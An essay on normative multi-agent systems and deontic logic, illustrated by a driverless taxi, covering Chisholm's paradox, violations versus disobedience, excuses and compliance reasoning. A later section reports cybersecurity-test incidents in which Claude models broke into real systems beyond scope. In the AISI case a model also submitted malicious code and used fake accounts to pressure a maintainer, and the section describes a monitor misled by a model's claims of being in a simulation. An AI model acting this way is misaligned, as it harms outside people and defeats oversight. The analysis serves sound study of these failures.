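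The taxi violates the norms at 14:05 and at 09:30 whether or not anyone notices. The city needs different equipment to detect each violation. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest alarms that go off when an agent performs a listed action, and a clock that signals when a deadline has passed. For checks that are too resource-intensive to run constantly, they propose periodic or random inspection. When a check needs information the system does not have, they would delegate it to people. For example, the city's software can detect at 11:00 that a report has arrived, but a person may have to find out whether the report is true.

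### Exceptions: no duty, or a violation without a fine

Suppose the taxi was doing 62 because its passenger was having a heart attack. The city can change the norm's condition to "in the zone with no medical emergency on board". The speed norm then never detaches, so the taxi violates nothing. Or the city can leave the norm as it is, record a violation at 14:05 and waive the fine.

Dell'Anna and colleagues analyse the effect of changing a norm's condition, using the example of a 10-kilometre road with a limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer also wants no car to stay on the road for more than 35 minutes, but a car that obeys the limit needs 40, so obeying the norm defeats the designer's aim. If the limit applies only when traffic is heavy, it detaches on fewer paths, and some paths that used to be violations no longer are. Cutting the fine to 5 euros may change how cars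 drive in much the same way, but every path that was a violation remains one. Waiving a fine also leaves the violation in place and changes only what it costs.

An exception in the norm's condition has the same drawback as one in a speed limiter, because the city has to recognise the emergency before it can apply the norm. A waiver lets the city make that judgement later, but the city's records will then list violations by taxis that arguably did the right thing.

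The two treatments give different results when another duty depends on the violation. Suppose the city requires a taxi breaking the speed limit to switch on its hazard lights as a warning to others. If the emergency prevents the speed norm from detaching, the taxi is not breaking the limit and has no duty to warn. If the city merely waives the fine, the duty to warn remains, which seems better for a pedestrian about to cross. The city could also base the duty on the taxi's speed instead of the violation.

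### Chisholm's puzzle

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise from the violation of another duty, include many ordinary ones, such as duties to apologise, pay compensation or hand in a late report. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they cause trouble for standard deontic logic. His example concerned a man who ought to help his neighbours, but a taxi serves as well:

1. The taxi ought not to speed.
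2. It ought to be that if the taxi does not speed, its hazard lights are off.
3. If the taxi speeds, its hazard lights ought to be on.
4. The taxi speeds.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let s mean "the taxi speeds" and h mean "its hazard lights are on". The most direct translation leads to a contradiction in four steps:

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
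| 1 | O(¬s) | given |
| 2 | O(¬s → ¬h) | given |
| 3 | s → O(h) | given |
| 4 | s | given |
| 5 | O(¬s) → O(¬h) | from 2, because "ought" carries over from an "if" to its "then" |
| 6 | O(¬h) | from 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(h) | from 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O(¬h) | from 7, because obligations never conflict |

Steps 6 and 8 contradict each other. Braga, Haeusler and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, give the same derivation and explain why it matters to software developers. A fault-tolerant system has to specify what should happen when an agent violates a norm. A logic that becomes inconsistent at that point fails in exactly the cases the corrective rule was written to handle.

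Rewriting the sentences within standard deontic logic does not help. Sentence 3 could become O(s → h), but this follows from sentence 1 alone, by the same inference as in Ross's paradox, so it adds nothing specific about hazard lights. Sentence 2 could become ¬s → O(¬h), but this follows from sentence 4, because in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false.

Allowing conflicting obligations is not enough either. The taxi would then have a duty to keep its hazard lights off and a duty to switch them on, although nothing in the four sentences suggests such a dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a further problem, the pragmatic oddity. Standard deontic logic combines separate obligations into one, so O(¬s) and O(h) together imply that the taxi ought to stay within the limit with its hazard lights flashing.

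*Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that the paradox still lacks a definitive solution because it contains several problems, including how to formalise conditional "oughts" and how unconditional ones depend on context. The main proposed solutions give up different things.

### Conditional obligation

One approach treats "if the taxi speeds, its lights ought to be on" as a single statement about two sentences, written O(h | s), and not as an ordinary "if" with an obligation after it. To interpret it, logicians rank possible worlds from better to worse. O(h | s) is true if the lights are on in all the best worlds where the taxi speeds. A ranking that fits the example is:

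1. The taxi keeps to the limit with its lights off.
2. It keeps to the limit with its lights on.
3. It speeds with its lights on.
4. It speeds with its lights off.

The best worlds overall contain no speeding, so sentence 1 is true. The best worlds without speeding have the lights off, and the best worlds with speeding have them on, so sentences 2 and 3 are also true. The taxi can speed in the actual world without contradicting any of the three sentences.

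Unfortunately, the ranking does not yield an unconditional duty for the speeding taxi to switch on its lights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of detaching a duty:

- Factual detachment: if p is true, and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory.
- Deontic detachment: if p is obligatory, and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory.

Under factual detachment, the taxi has a duty to switch its lights on because it is speeding, whereas under deontic detachment it has a duty to keep them off because it ought not to be speeding. Accepting both without restriction brings the conflict back, so most logicians have chosen one. The ranking supports deontic detachment, but its defenders must then explain the purpose of a conditional duty if its condition can be met without any duty following.

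Normative multi-agent systems rely on factual detachment because they derive norm instances from facts. This also has a drawback, which the philosopher James Forrester illustrated in 1984 with the rule that if a man kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is going to kill her, unrestricted factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her.

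A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. A taxi doing 70 can't get below the limit within a tenth of a second, so for that instant it ought to have its lights on. It can get below the limit within ten seconds, so it still ought to slow down by then. To use this compromise, the designer has to specify exactly what counts as settled.

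The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones let agents' decisions help determine which facts count as fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent could then escape a duty by deciding to break it. On their account, a taxi whose software has planned to speed would have an "actual" duty to use its hazard lights and only an "ideal" duty to keep to the limit. But the software can still change its plan, so the limit should still guide it.

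Attaching times to obligations also helps in many cases. If someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, the duty to help applies until Friday, and if they fail, the duty to apologise applies on Saturday. Times are less useful for the hazard lights, which ought to be on while the taxi is speeding. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues that rankings of worlds still cannot adequately represent contrary-to-duty obligations. To address this, Won separates "ought" sentences that state rules from those that give a judgement, much like the distinction between a general norm and its instance.

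### Chains of duties

Governatori and others instead write a primary duty and its replacements as a chain. The chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c means that a is obligatory, b becomes obligatory if the agent violates a, and c becomes obligatory if the agent violates b too. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days. If the customer misses that deadline, they must pay with 5 percent interest within 15 days, and if they miss that one too, with 10 percent interest within a month.

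Lang, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, works through a chain about parking: on weekends, do not park downtown ⊗ pay a fine. Given that it is the weekend and that someone has parked downtown, the logic derives a duty to pay the fine. Lang then proves that, for deriving obligations, a chain does nothing that ordinary formulas could not do. For example, a ⊗ b ⊗ c can be replaced by:

O(a) ∧ (¬a → O(b)) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → O(c))

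This result helps explain how chains avoid Chisholm's contradiction. The chain "do not speed ⊗ switch on the hazard lights" translates into O(¬s) ∧ (s → O(h)), which is the conjunction of sentences 1 and 3 of the puzzle. The contradiction disappears because the underlying logic, which is weaker than standard deontic logic, lacks the principle used at step 5. Sentences 1 and 2 therefore no longer imply that the lights ought to be off. Adding both that principle and the ban on conflicts would bring the contradiction back.

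Some useful inferences are also invalid in the weaker logic. For example, "the taxi ought to pull over and stop" no longer implies "the taxi ought to pull over". A designer who needs such inferences has to add principles back and check that they do not reintroduce the puzzle.

A chain also specifies that fulfilling the later duty makes up for the earlier violation, a detail Lang's translation omits. Governatori counts a process as compliant if the agent has compensated for all its violations. An agent can violate a compensating duty and then compensate for that violation, so his definition applies recursively down the chain. He also offers a stricter version, in which making up for a missed compensation does not make up for the original violation.

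This suits the invoice, where the supplier presumably cares mostly about getting its money with interest. It suits speeding less well, because an owner who pays 100 euros every time the taxi speeds would count as compliant, as if the fine were a toll. Governatori does say that some violations cannot be compensated, and *Thou Shalt is not You Will* notes that a duty may respond to a violation without legally compensating for it. Hazard lights, for example, warn pedestrians but do not make amends for the speeding. A city that uses chains therefore has to decide, for each link, whether the later duty compensates for the violation or only responds to it.

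### Tracking violations over time

Another approach makes violations part of the logic. Early systems marked only whether a state contained a violation, and later ones also recorded which norm was violated. Neither could distinguish a taxi that broke a norm once from one that broke it five times. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, solve this by labelling each violation with the time it occurred.

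Their operators record which agent violated which norm, when the norm began to apply and when the violation occurred. One operator covers violations by acting, such as speeding, and another covers violations by omission, such as failing to file a report. They define the other notions from these:

- An act is forbidden if performing it leads to a new violation in every possible next state.
- An act is obligatory before a deadline if the deadline will certainly arrive, no new violation occurs before then, and failing to perform the act by then produces a violation.

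Once a violation has occurred, it remains true at every later moment that it occurred, even if the agent repairs it. Further operators record whether and when the agent has repaired the violation, and whether and when it has been punished. In the trace above, the taxi violates the report norm at 09:30 on Tuesday. If the city accepts a late report as a repair, the violation counts as repaired from 11:00, but it counts as punished only when the owner pays.

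Because violations are ordinary statements in this logic, one norm can use another's violation as its condition. In Mellema and Dignum's example, one norm forbids littering in a plaza. Violating it activates a second norm, which requires the litterer to pick up the litter before leaving or pay a fine. Throwing down another can is a new violation and creates a new duty. A third norm can require bystanders to call out the litterer, and a fourth can require people to call out bystanders who keep quiet.

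In Chisholm's puzzle, the taxi therefore has one norm against speeding, a second that requires lights off while it is not speeding, and a third that requires lights on when it violates the first. While the taxi speeds, the lights-off norm is inactive, so no conflict arises. The speed norm still applies, and the logic records that the taxi has violated it, which some other solutions fail to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for logics in which one rule can defeat another, because they have difficulty distinguishing a duty that the taxi has broken from one that no longer applies.

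This makes the logic complicated and limits what can be inferred in it. As with chains, a duty to do two things does not imply a duty to do each. Mellema and Dignum regard their way of marking which acts cause violations as preliminary and leave open whether a computer can always decide if a formula of the logic is valid. Their operators also attribute every violation to an agent, which makes some norms hard to express. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a warning light ought to come on if a car's doors are open, though it is nobody's task to switch it on. This is less of a problem for a driverless taxi, which can be responsible for its own lights.

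Mellema and Dignum's definition of a norm also makes waivers awkward, because the punishment remains due until it has taken place. A city that wants to forgive a fine has to add another way for that duty to end.

The logic also cannot represent two simultaneous duties under the same norm with different deadlines, which is a more serious limitation for a busy taxi. In Mellema and Dignum's example, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or missed its deadline. A taxi that finishes one trip at 09:30 and another at 11:00 should owe two reports, but in this logic the second is not obligatory until the taxi has filed the first or missed its deadline. Creating a separate norm instance for each trip, as Akinkunmi and Babalola do for each order, would represent both deadlines at once.

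## The difference between violating a norm and disobeying it

A taxi that does 62 km/h in a 50 zone violates the speed norm whether its software chose that speed or its brakes failed. Disobedience is a narrower idea. Slavkovik and colleagues define it as the intentional violation of a norm, and a violation is intentional only if four conditions hold:

1. The behaviour was the agent's own doing.
2. The agent could have done otherwise.
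3. The agent knew the norm and knew that it applied.
4. The agent acted contrary to the norm on purpose.

### Violations that are not disobedience

Suppose the taxi is waiting at a red light when a lorry hits it and pushes it over the stop line. The taxi has crossed on red, but the crossing was not its own doing.

If the brakes fail on a steep hill, nobody else moves the taxi, but its software can do nothing to keep it below 50. How much this excuses the taxi depends on how far back we look. If the software had detected worn brakes that morning and set off anyway, it could have done otherwise then. It may also have disobeyed a different norm, such as a ban on driving with a known defect.

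The taxi may not know that a norm exists, for example because a branch hides the sign for a new 30 km/h limit. Or it may know the general norm but lack the fact that turns it into a norm instance, as when it knows that the limit in the zone is 50 but misreads its map and places the boundary 200 metres too far along the road. Slavkovik and colleagues call a violation unintentional when the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. They treat such violations as a symptom that the institution has not made clear which norms are in force or whom they bind. That fits the hidden sign, since the city should cut the branch, but not the brake failure, since the taxi knew the limit.

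A taxi can also know the limit, be able to keep to it, and exceed it while trying to comply. For example, its speed controller may aim for 50 and overshoot to 53 at the bottom of a slope.

An agent can break a norm "on purpose" even when breaking it is not its goal. The taxi that speeds on an empty road does so only to arrive sooner, and a higher limit would serve that goal just as well. Slavkovik and colleagues still count it as disobedient, because it knew the limit and chose to exceed it. Only some disobedient agents, such as protesters, want others to see them break the norm.

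The psychologist Bertram Malle observed that people explain intentional behaviour by citing the agent's reasons and unintentional behaviour by citing causes. "It was running late" gives a reason for speeding, while "the brake line had corroded" gives a cause. With software, the two are harder to tell apart. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a passenger asking a driverless car why it ran a stop sign. The car replies that driving is optimised for efficiency. That answer could mean that the car weighed the stop sign against the delay and chose to go on, or that its software never took the sign into account.

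### When the outcome depends on several agents

Some norms, such as "there must be no collisions on this road", describe what ought to be the case without specifying what a particular agent ought to do. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that we may prefer the sun to shine, but we do not say that it should. One remedy is to restrict obligations to things the agent controls, but on a shared road each agent controls only part of what happens.

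Logicians study this with STIT logics, named for "seeing to it that". In the version developed by the philosopher John Horty, the future is a tree of possible histories. An agent's choice at a given moment rules out some of these histories, and chance and other agents determine which of the remaining ones occurs. The agent sees to it that p if p is true in every history that its choice leaves open.

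The taxi at the red light chose to stay put. That choice left open some histories in which it remained behind the line and others in which the lorry pushed it across, so the taxi did not see to it that it crossed. The brake failure is less straightforward, because if the taxi speeds in every history that is still possible, it does so in every history its choice leaves open, and by this definition it sees to it that it speeds. A stricter operator, "deliberative" STIT, avoids this result by also requiring that p is false in at least one history possible at that moment.

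Horty argues that "the agent ought to do p" does not mean the same as "it ought to be that the agent does p". His example is a gambler with 5 dollars who can bet the money, ending up with 10 dollars or nothing, or keep it. The best history is the one where the gambler bets and wins, so it ought to be that the gambler bets, but nothing in the example makes betting the right choice. The same reasoning would oblige a taxi to speed if the best history were one where it sped and no pedestrian stepped out.

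Horty therefore ranks actions instead of histories. One action is better than another if every history it leaves open is at least as good as every history the other leaves open, and the reverse is not true. Betting could end better or worse than keeping the money, so neither action ranks above the other, and the gambler has no obligation either way. A taxi deciding whether to speed could be in the same position. Its duty to drive slowly would then have to come from the city's norm, not from the ranking.

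Another of Horty's examples involves two drivers who meet on a one-lane road with no time to stop or communicate. Each can swerve or continue, and there is only one direction in which to swerve:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | collision | no collision |
| **First driver continues** | no collision | collision |

Suppose two drivers both continue and crash. Looking back, the first driver can say "I ought to have swerved", since swerving would have avoided the collision given what the other driver did. But at the moment of choice, neither option was better. Pigozzi and van der Torre present this as a case of moral luck, in which factors outside an agent's control affect how we judge the agent. The driver may regret the choice but does not deserve blame for it.

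Whether an agent disobeyed a norm depends on what it could foresee when it acted, because it cannot knowingly defy a duty that depends on a choice it had no way to predict. If two driverless taxis crash in a city that forbids all collisions, and neither could have predicted the other's choice, both violate the norm without disobeying it.

### Duties that only a group can fulfil

Sometimes no single agent can do what a norm requires. Björnsson (2014), in *Essentially Shared Obligations*, describes three people living around a lake who learn that the solvent they use on their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the three people stop polluting. Together, the three seem obliged to save the fish. But if two of them will keep polluting, the third cannot save the fish, and Björnsson assumes that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. If the other two will stop,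 the fish will survive whatever the third does.

In one variation, each person knows that the others will refuse to stop, and that stopping alone would make the fish die slightly sooner. Björnsson concludes that perhaps none of the three then has a reason to stop, although the shared obligation remains and they are to blame if the fish die. They could also fulfil the obligation without cooperating, for example if each stopped only to avoid being complicit.

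Three taxi fleets could be in a similar position. Suppose their empty cars clog the street to a hospital, traffic clears only when two fleets withdraw, and the city orders the fleets to keep the street clear. If none withdraws, the norm is violated, but each fleet can truthfully say that it could not have cleared the street alone. The three fleets could have cleared it together, but the group is not an agent with intentions of its own, so it is unclear who has disobeyed. The city would do better to order each fleet to withdraw a certain number of cars, which each can do or refuse to do. Björnsson similarly treats the obligation to save the fish as distinct from any obligation each person has to stop polluting.

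Responsibility can also be divided between a single taxi's owner and its software. If the owner sets the taxi to exceed every limit and the software only applies the setting, the owner disobeys the limit through the taxi. If the software can weigh the setting against the limit and decline to apply it, both the owner and the software may meet the conditions for disobedience.

### Five kinds of excuse

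An excuse, as Slavkovik and colleagues use the word, is an argument that the agent could not help violating the norm. They report a list by Guido Boella and co-authors of five kinds, which the taxi can illustrate:

- **Knowledge:** the agent lacked relevant knowledge, as when a branch hid the sign.
- **Power:** the agent was unable to comply, as when the brakes failed.
- **Conflicting norms:** the agent gave priority to another norm, for example by stopping for an ambulance where stopping is forbidden.
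- **Interpretation:** the agent did not think that the case counted as one the norm covers. For example, it took a hospital driveway to be outside the zone.
- **What others do:** the agent did what everyone does, such as driving at 60 on a road where all the other cars do.

An agent that did not know about a norm, or could not comply with it, did not disobey it. Neither did an agent that really interpreted the norm as allowing its action, though such an interpretation is easy to invent afterwards. A taxi that appeals to a conflicting norm admits that it knew the rule and chose to break it. Even if it could not satisfy both norms, it chose which to violate, so its argument is closer to a justification than an excuse.

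The weakest excuse is that other cars do the same, since their speed does not stop the taxi from slowing down. This excuse is more plausible if the taxi learned to drive from recordings of human drivers and inferred from them that 60 was allowed, but then it rests on the taxi's lack of knowledge about the limit.

The philosopher Bernard Gert has a shorter list of excuses: limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure. Lack of time matters especially in driving, where a car may have a fraction of a second to work out which rule applies. Slavkovik and colleagues leave the differences between kinds of excuse to future work, but a city would need to distinguish them, because it is responsible for fixing a hidden sign, while the owner or maker is responsible for a faulty brake.

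### Only an agent that can obey can disobey

*Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* (Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz, 2022) sets aside figurative uses of "disobey" and argues that an agent truly disobeys only through an action that presupposes some understanding of the instruction it violates. The paper warns that research on "rebel" robots can confuse true disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform. People often do the same when they say that a broken machine "refuses" to work.

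An agent that can disobey a norm can also obey it, as two taxis illustrate. The first has a mechanical limiter that cuts in at 50 and no information about speed limits. It never speeds while the limiter works, but it is not obeying the limit, and if the limiter breaks and it reaches 70, it is not disobeying either. Regimentation of this kind makes a car conform without making it obedient. The second taxi reads the signs and sets its speed accordingly. To disobey a sign, it has to grasp what following the sign would involve, and an agent that grasps this and can act on it can also follow the sign.

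Mirsky (2025) says in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that a machine with no autonomy cannot intentionally disobey, although it may look rebellious if it misinterprets an instruction. An example is a factory arm that repeats the same movements whether or not the part is in place. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues likewise separate malfunctions from deliberate non-compliance. They say a machine can deliberately fail to comply only if it is in some sense "aware" that someone is asking it to do something, instead of reacting directly to the input.

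The argument leaves open how much an agent must understand a norm to obey or disobey it. Designers of older agents could point to a norm stored in the agent's memory and a procedure that consulted it. Language models have no such list, but one can test whether a model's behaviour changes when someone states the norm, rephrases it, or changes the facts that make it apply. A limiter passes only the crudest version of this test, since it responds to one signal in one way. A model that adjusts to a rule in unfamiliar wording and circumstances has at least some of the understanding that obedience requires.

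### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The task in each test was to find secret information on a target machine. The evaluators told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

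| Model | What it did | How it described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name | simulated, until it recognised the company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | real, but part of the exercise |
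| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after failing to abandon an impossible task | part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. By September the company had changed its mind, conceding that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

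The models carried out the intrusions themselves, choosing the steps without a person intervening. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* instead attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain, since one outside partner built all four tests. The partner's role helps explain how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked those systems.

The models could also have done otherwise. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to the model's input. When they reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. Without the reminder, it never did. If the model took three more turns after the reminder, the figure fell to 40 percent. Mythos 5 could obey in the sense that it responded to a stated rule, but its own recent activity could override the instruction.

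The early version of Opus 4.6 has a partial excuse, because it lacked the power to end the session. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It could still have refrained from attacking anyone else.

### What the models knew

Mythos 5 knew the general norm. At one point it wrote that publishing its software in the real repository would be a real-world attack and not okay, but it then concluded that the repository was probably simulated. It was wrong about whether the repository was real, which determined whether the norm applied. If the mistake was honest, it resembles the taxi's misreading of its map.

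Anthropic found signs of what it calls "biased reasoning" in Mythos 5, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly read it that way in only about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 percent well before the model published anything.

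Training may have contributed. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. But Anthropic did not find a definitive cause.

None of this establishes what the model believed. Its answers depended on how the researchers put the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when they described the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent when they didn't. Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false descriptions. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

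An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking for violations. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

A harmful act does not by itself prove bad intent either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model may have benign reasons for a bad action, and that researchers who investigate worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Anthropic has given METR access to investigate these four incidents.

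### Error, recklessness or disobedience

The early version of Opus 4.6 comes closest to having simply made a mistake. It treated the systems it entered as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility that an unrelated third party was involved in only 1 percent. It was also careless, because it never questioned whether it had permission.

Opus 4.7 has something like an excuse of interpretation, because it knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. The replays support this reading. The model acted on the company's site in 69 percent of unmodified replays and in 67 percent when researchers added proof that the business was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. An agent set on defying the rule would presumably have carried on. But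 the excuse is weak, because the model questioned its permission in only 1.5 percent of replays and, when researchers asked who had given it permission, always conceded that it had none.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case. At the point where it committed to its plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Although this looks like disobedience, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route when researchers told it unambiguously that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. In 22 percent of those replays, it looked for a simulated alternative. If it had intended to attack a real system, learning that the system was real would have given it no reason to stop.

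Recklessness describes this better than error or disobedience. Mythos 5 recognised a serious chance that the norm applied and went ahead anyway, stopping reliably only when the evidence was conclusive. A taxi would be reckless in the same way if its map gave a speed limit of 70 and every sign it passed gave 50, but it kept driving at 70 until an official told it the map was wrong.

Recklessness also exposes a weakness in requiring knowledge for disobedience. An agent that interprets every inconvenient fact in its own favour never quite knows that a norm applies, so by that standard it never quite disobeys. An institution can deal with this by refusing to excuse ignorance when the agent had good evidence and explained it away. The violation is still unintentional, but the agent no longer benefits from its bias.

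A separate incident comes closer to disobedience. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access it had deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

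Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This appears to be a model acting against a norm it knows applies. But its answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides it when nobody asks.

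Another limitation of the recreations is that a model that calls them simulated is right. The people it attacks do not exist, so it does not violate a norm against harming real people. Anthropic had the same difficulty with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In its own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. The real incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 gave the same reason for its actions when its targets were real.

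## How an agent decides whether to comply

A self-driving taxi that can detect and obey the speed limit still has to decide whether to obey it. Its designers can have it compare the gain from speeding with the likely fine, train it with penalties until it learns to comply, or have it reason about the limit's purpose. These methods can lead to different decisions on the same road.

### Weighing the fine

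Suppose that speeding through the zone gains the taxi's owner an amount g, that the city detects a speeding car with probability p, and that the fine is S. The expected fine is then p × S, and an agent that cares only about money speeds when

g > p × S

Suppose arriving sooner is worth 30 euros to the taxi, because it can fit in another fare, and the fine for speeding is 100 euros. If the cameras catch one speeding taxi in five, p is 0.2 and the expected fine is 20 euros, so the taxi gains 10 euros on average by speeding. If the city adds cameras and p rises to 0.4, the expected fine is 40 euros and the taxi does better to keep to the limit. Speeding breaks even at p = 0.3. The city could also deter speeding without adding cameras by raising the fine above 150 euros.

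Slavkovik and colleagues describe the taxi that speeds on an empty road in much the same way, as an agent that expects either to go unpunished or to find the sanction worth accepting. They add that a city can't just keep raising S. Agents ignore a norm if its sanction is too weak, but an excessive sanction, such as executing people for walking on the grass, disrupts the society the norm is meant to help.

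The inequality assumes the agent is indifferent to risk. An owner who could not afford a sudden 100-euro bill might comply even at p = 0.2. It also assumes the agent has a good estimate of p. A taxi that has learned where the cameras are faces a high p beside them and almost none elsewhere, so it slows down for the cameras and speeds up after them. Finally, S must be a cost to whoever makes the decision, which it may not be if someone else pays the fine.

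### Planning with penalties

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner that assigns penalty points for breaking rules and compares whole plans. In one of its two test settings, a self-driving car chooses its route through a small city with 14 locations and its speed on each stretch of road. Speeding adds 1 to 3 points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. Rolling through a stop sign adds 2, and entering a road marked "Do not enter" adds 3.

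For each plan, the program works out which rules apply at each step and which of them the car would break, then adds up the points and the travel time. In its ordinary mode it minimises points first and time second. In emergency mode it reverses the order. On one trip the two modes chose these plans:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Take a longer route and stop for a school bus | 0 | 67 |
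| Emergency | Enter the closed road and drive at 45 to 85 mph where the limits are 15 to 45 | 15 | 30 |

In emergencies, an earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan ignored the rules and picked the plan with the fewest steps, so it treated running a red light as no worse than slightly exceeding the speed limit. Tummala and Inclezan's newer planner assigns penalty points to violations, but its emergency mode compares points only when two plans are equally fast. It would therefore accept any number of points to save a single unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan also describe a mode that finds the plan with the fewest points among those that arrive by a set time. This seems better suited to a hospital trip, where the patient needs to arrive soon enough and a few more seconds may not matter.

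An agent can be designed never to commit certain violations, whatever it would gain by them. Tummala and Inclezan first set the penalty for failing to stop for pedestrians at 3 points, the same as for other serious offences, but then raised it to 50 and had the program reject every plan with a 50-point penalty. In one emergency scenario, their car stops for people crossing the road, whereas the older planner's car drives on. However, their car approaches that crossing at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. The ban covers only the rules that the designers flagged as protecting people, and they did not flag the speed limit, although it protects pedestrians too.

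The planner penalizes every violation, whether or not anyone would notice it, which is equivalent to setting p, the probability of detection, to 1. A car that plans this way has no reason to slow down only for cameras. The points it assigns rate how serious each violation is more than they predict what the owner will pay.

### What a price leaves out

When p is 0.2, a taxi that uses the inequality treats speeding as if it had a price of 20 euros. That figure depends only on the number of cameras and the size of the fine, so it is the same whether the street is empty or full of schoolchildren. If the cameras break down, the price falls to zero and the taxi has no reason to slow down, though speeding is as dangerous to pedestrians as before. An owner who gains enough from speeding never has to comply, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the city has forbidden it.

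A penalty can also deter violations that ought to happen. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) discusses a park that is closed to vehicles to keep visitors safe. If a visitor has a heart attack there, an ambulance should drive in, but the threat of punishment makes an agent less willing to do so. Suppose the taxi is carrying a patient and p is 0.4. If g includes only the 30 euros from an extra fare, the taxi should stay at 50 according to the inequality. Its designers could add the patient's health to g, but they would have to express it in euros and compare it with a fine that the city didn't intend as a measure of health.

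Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that this reasoning is backwards. Sanctions cannot determine whether breaking a norm is legitimate, and should instead depend on whether it was. A taxi that accepted this would not treat a violation as allowed merely because nobody was likely to punish it.

The city can still use the inequality to predict what an owner who cares only about money will do, and so to estimate how much enforcement it needs, without knowing anything about the taxi's software. The inequality is less useful for deciding how a taxi ought to drive.

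### Penalties in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total reward. A taxi rewarded only for finishing trips will learn to speed. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore adds a second reward function to the one for the task. A logic program checks each action against the norms, and the second function penalises any action that breaks one. Because the two rewards stay separate, designers can tell the agent to put compliance first.

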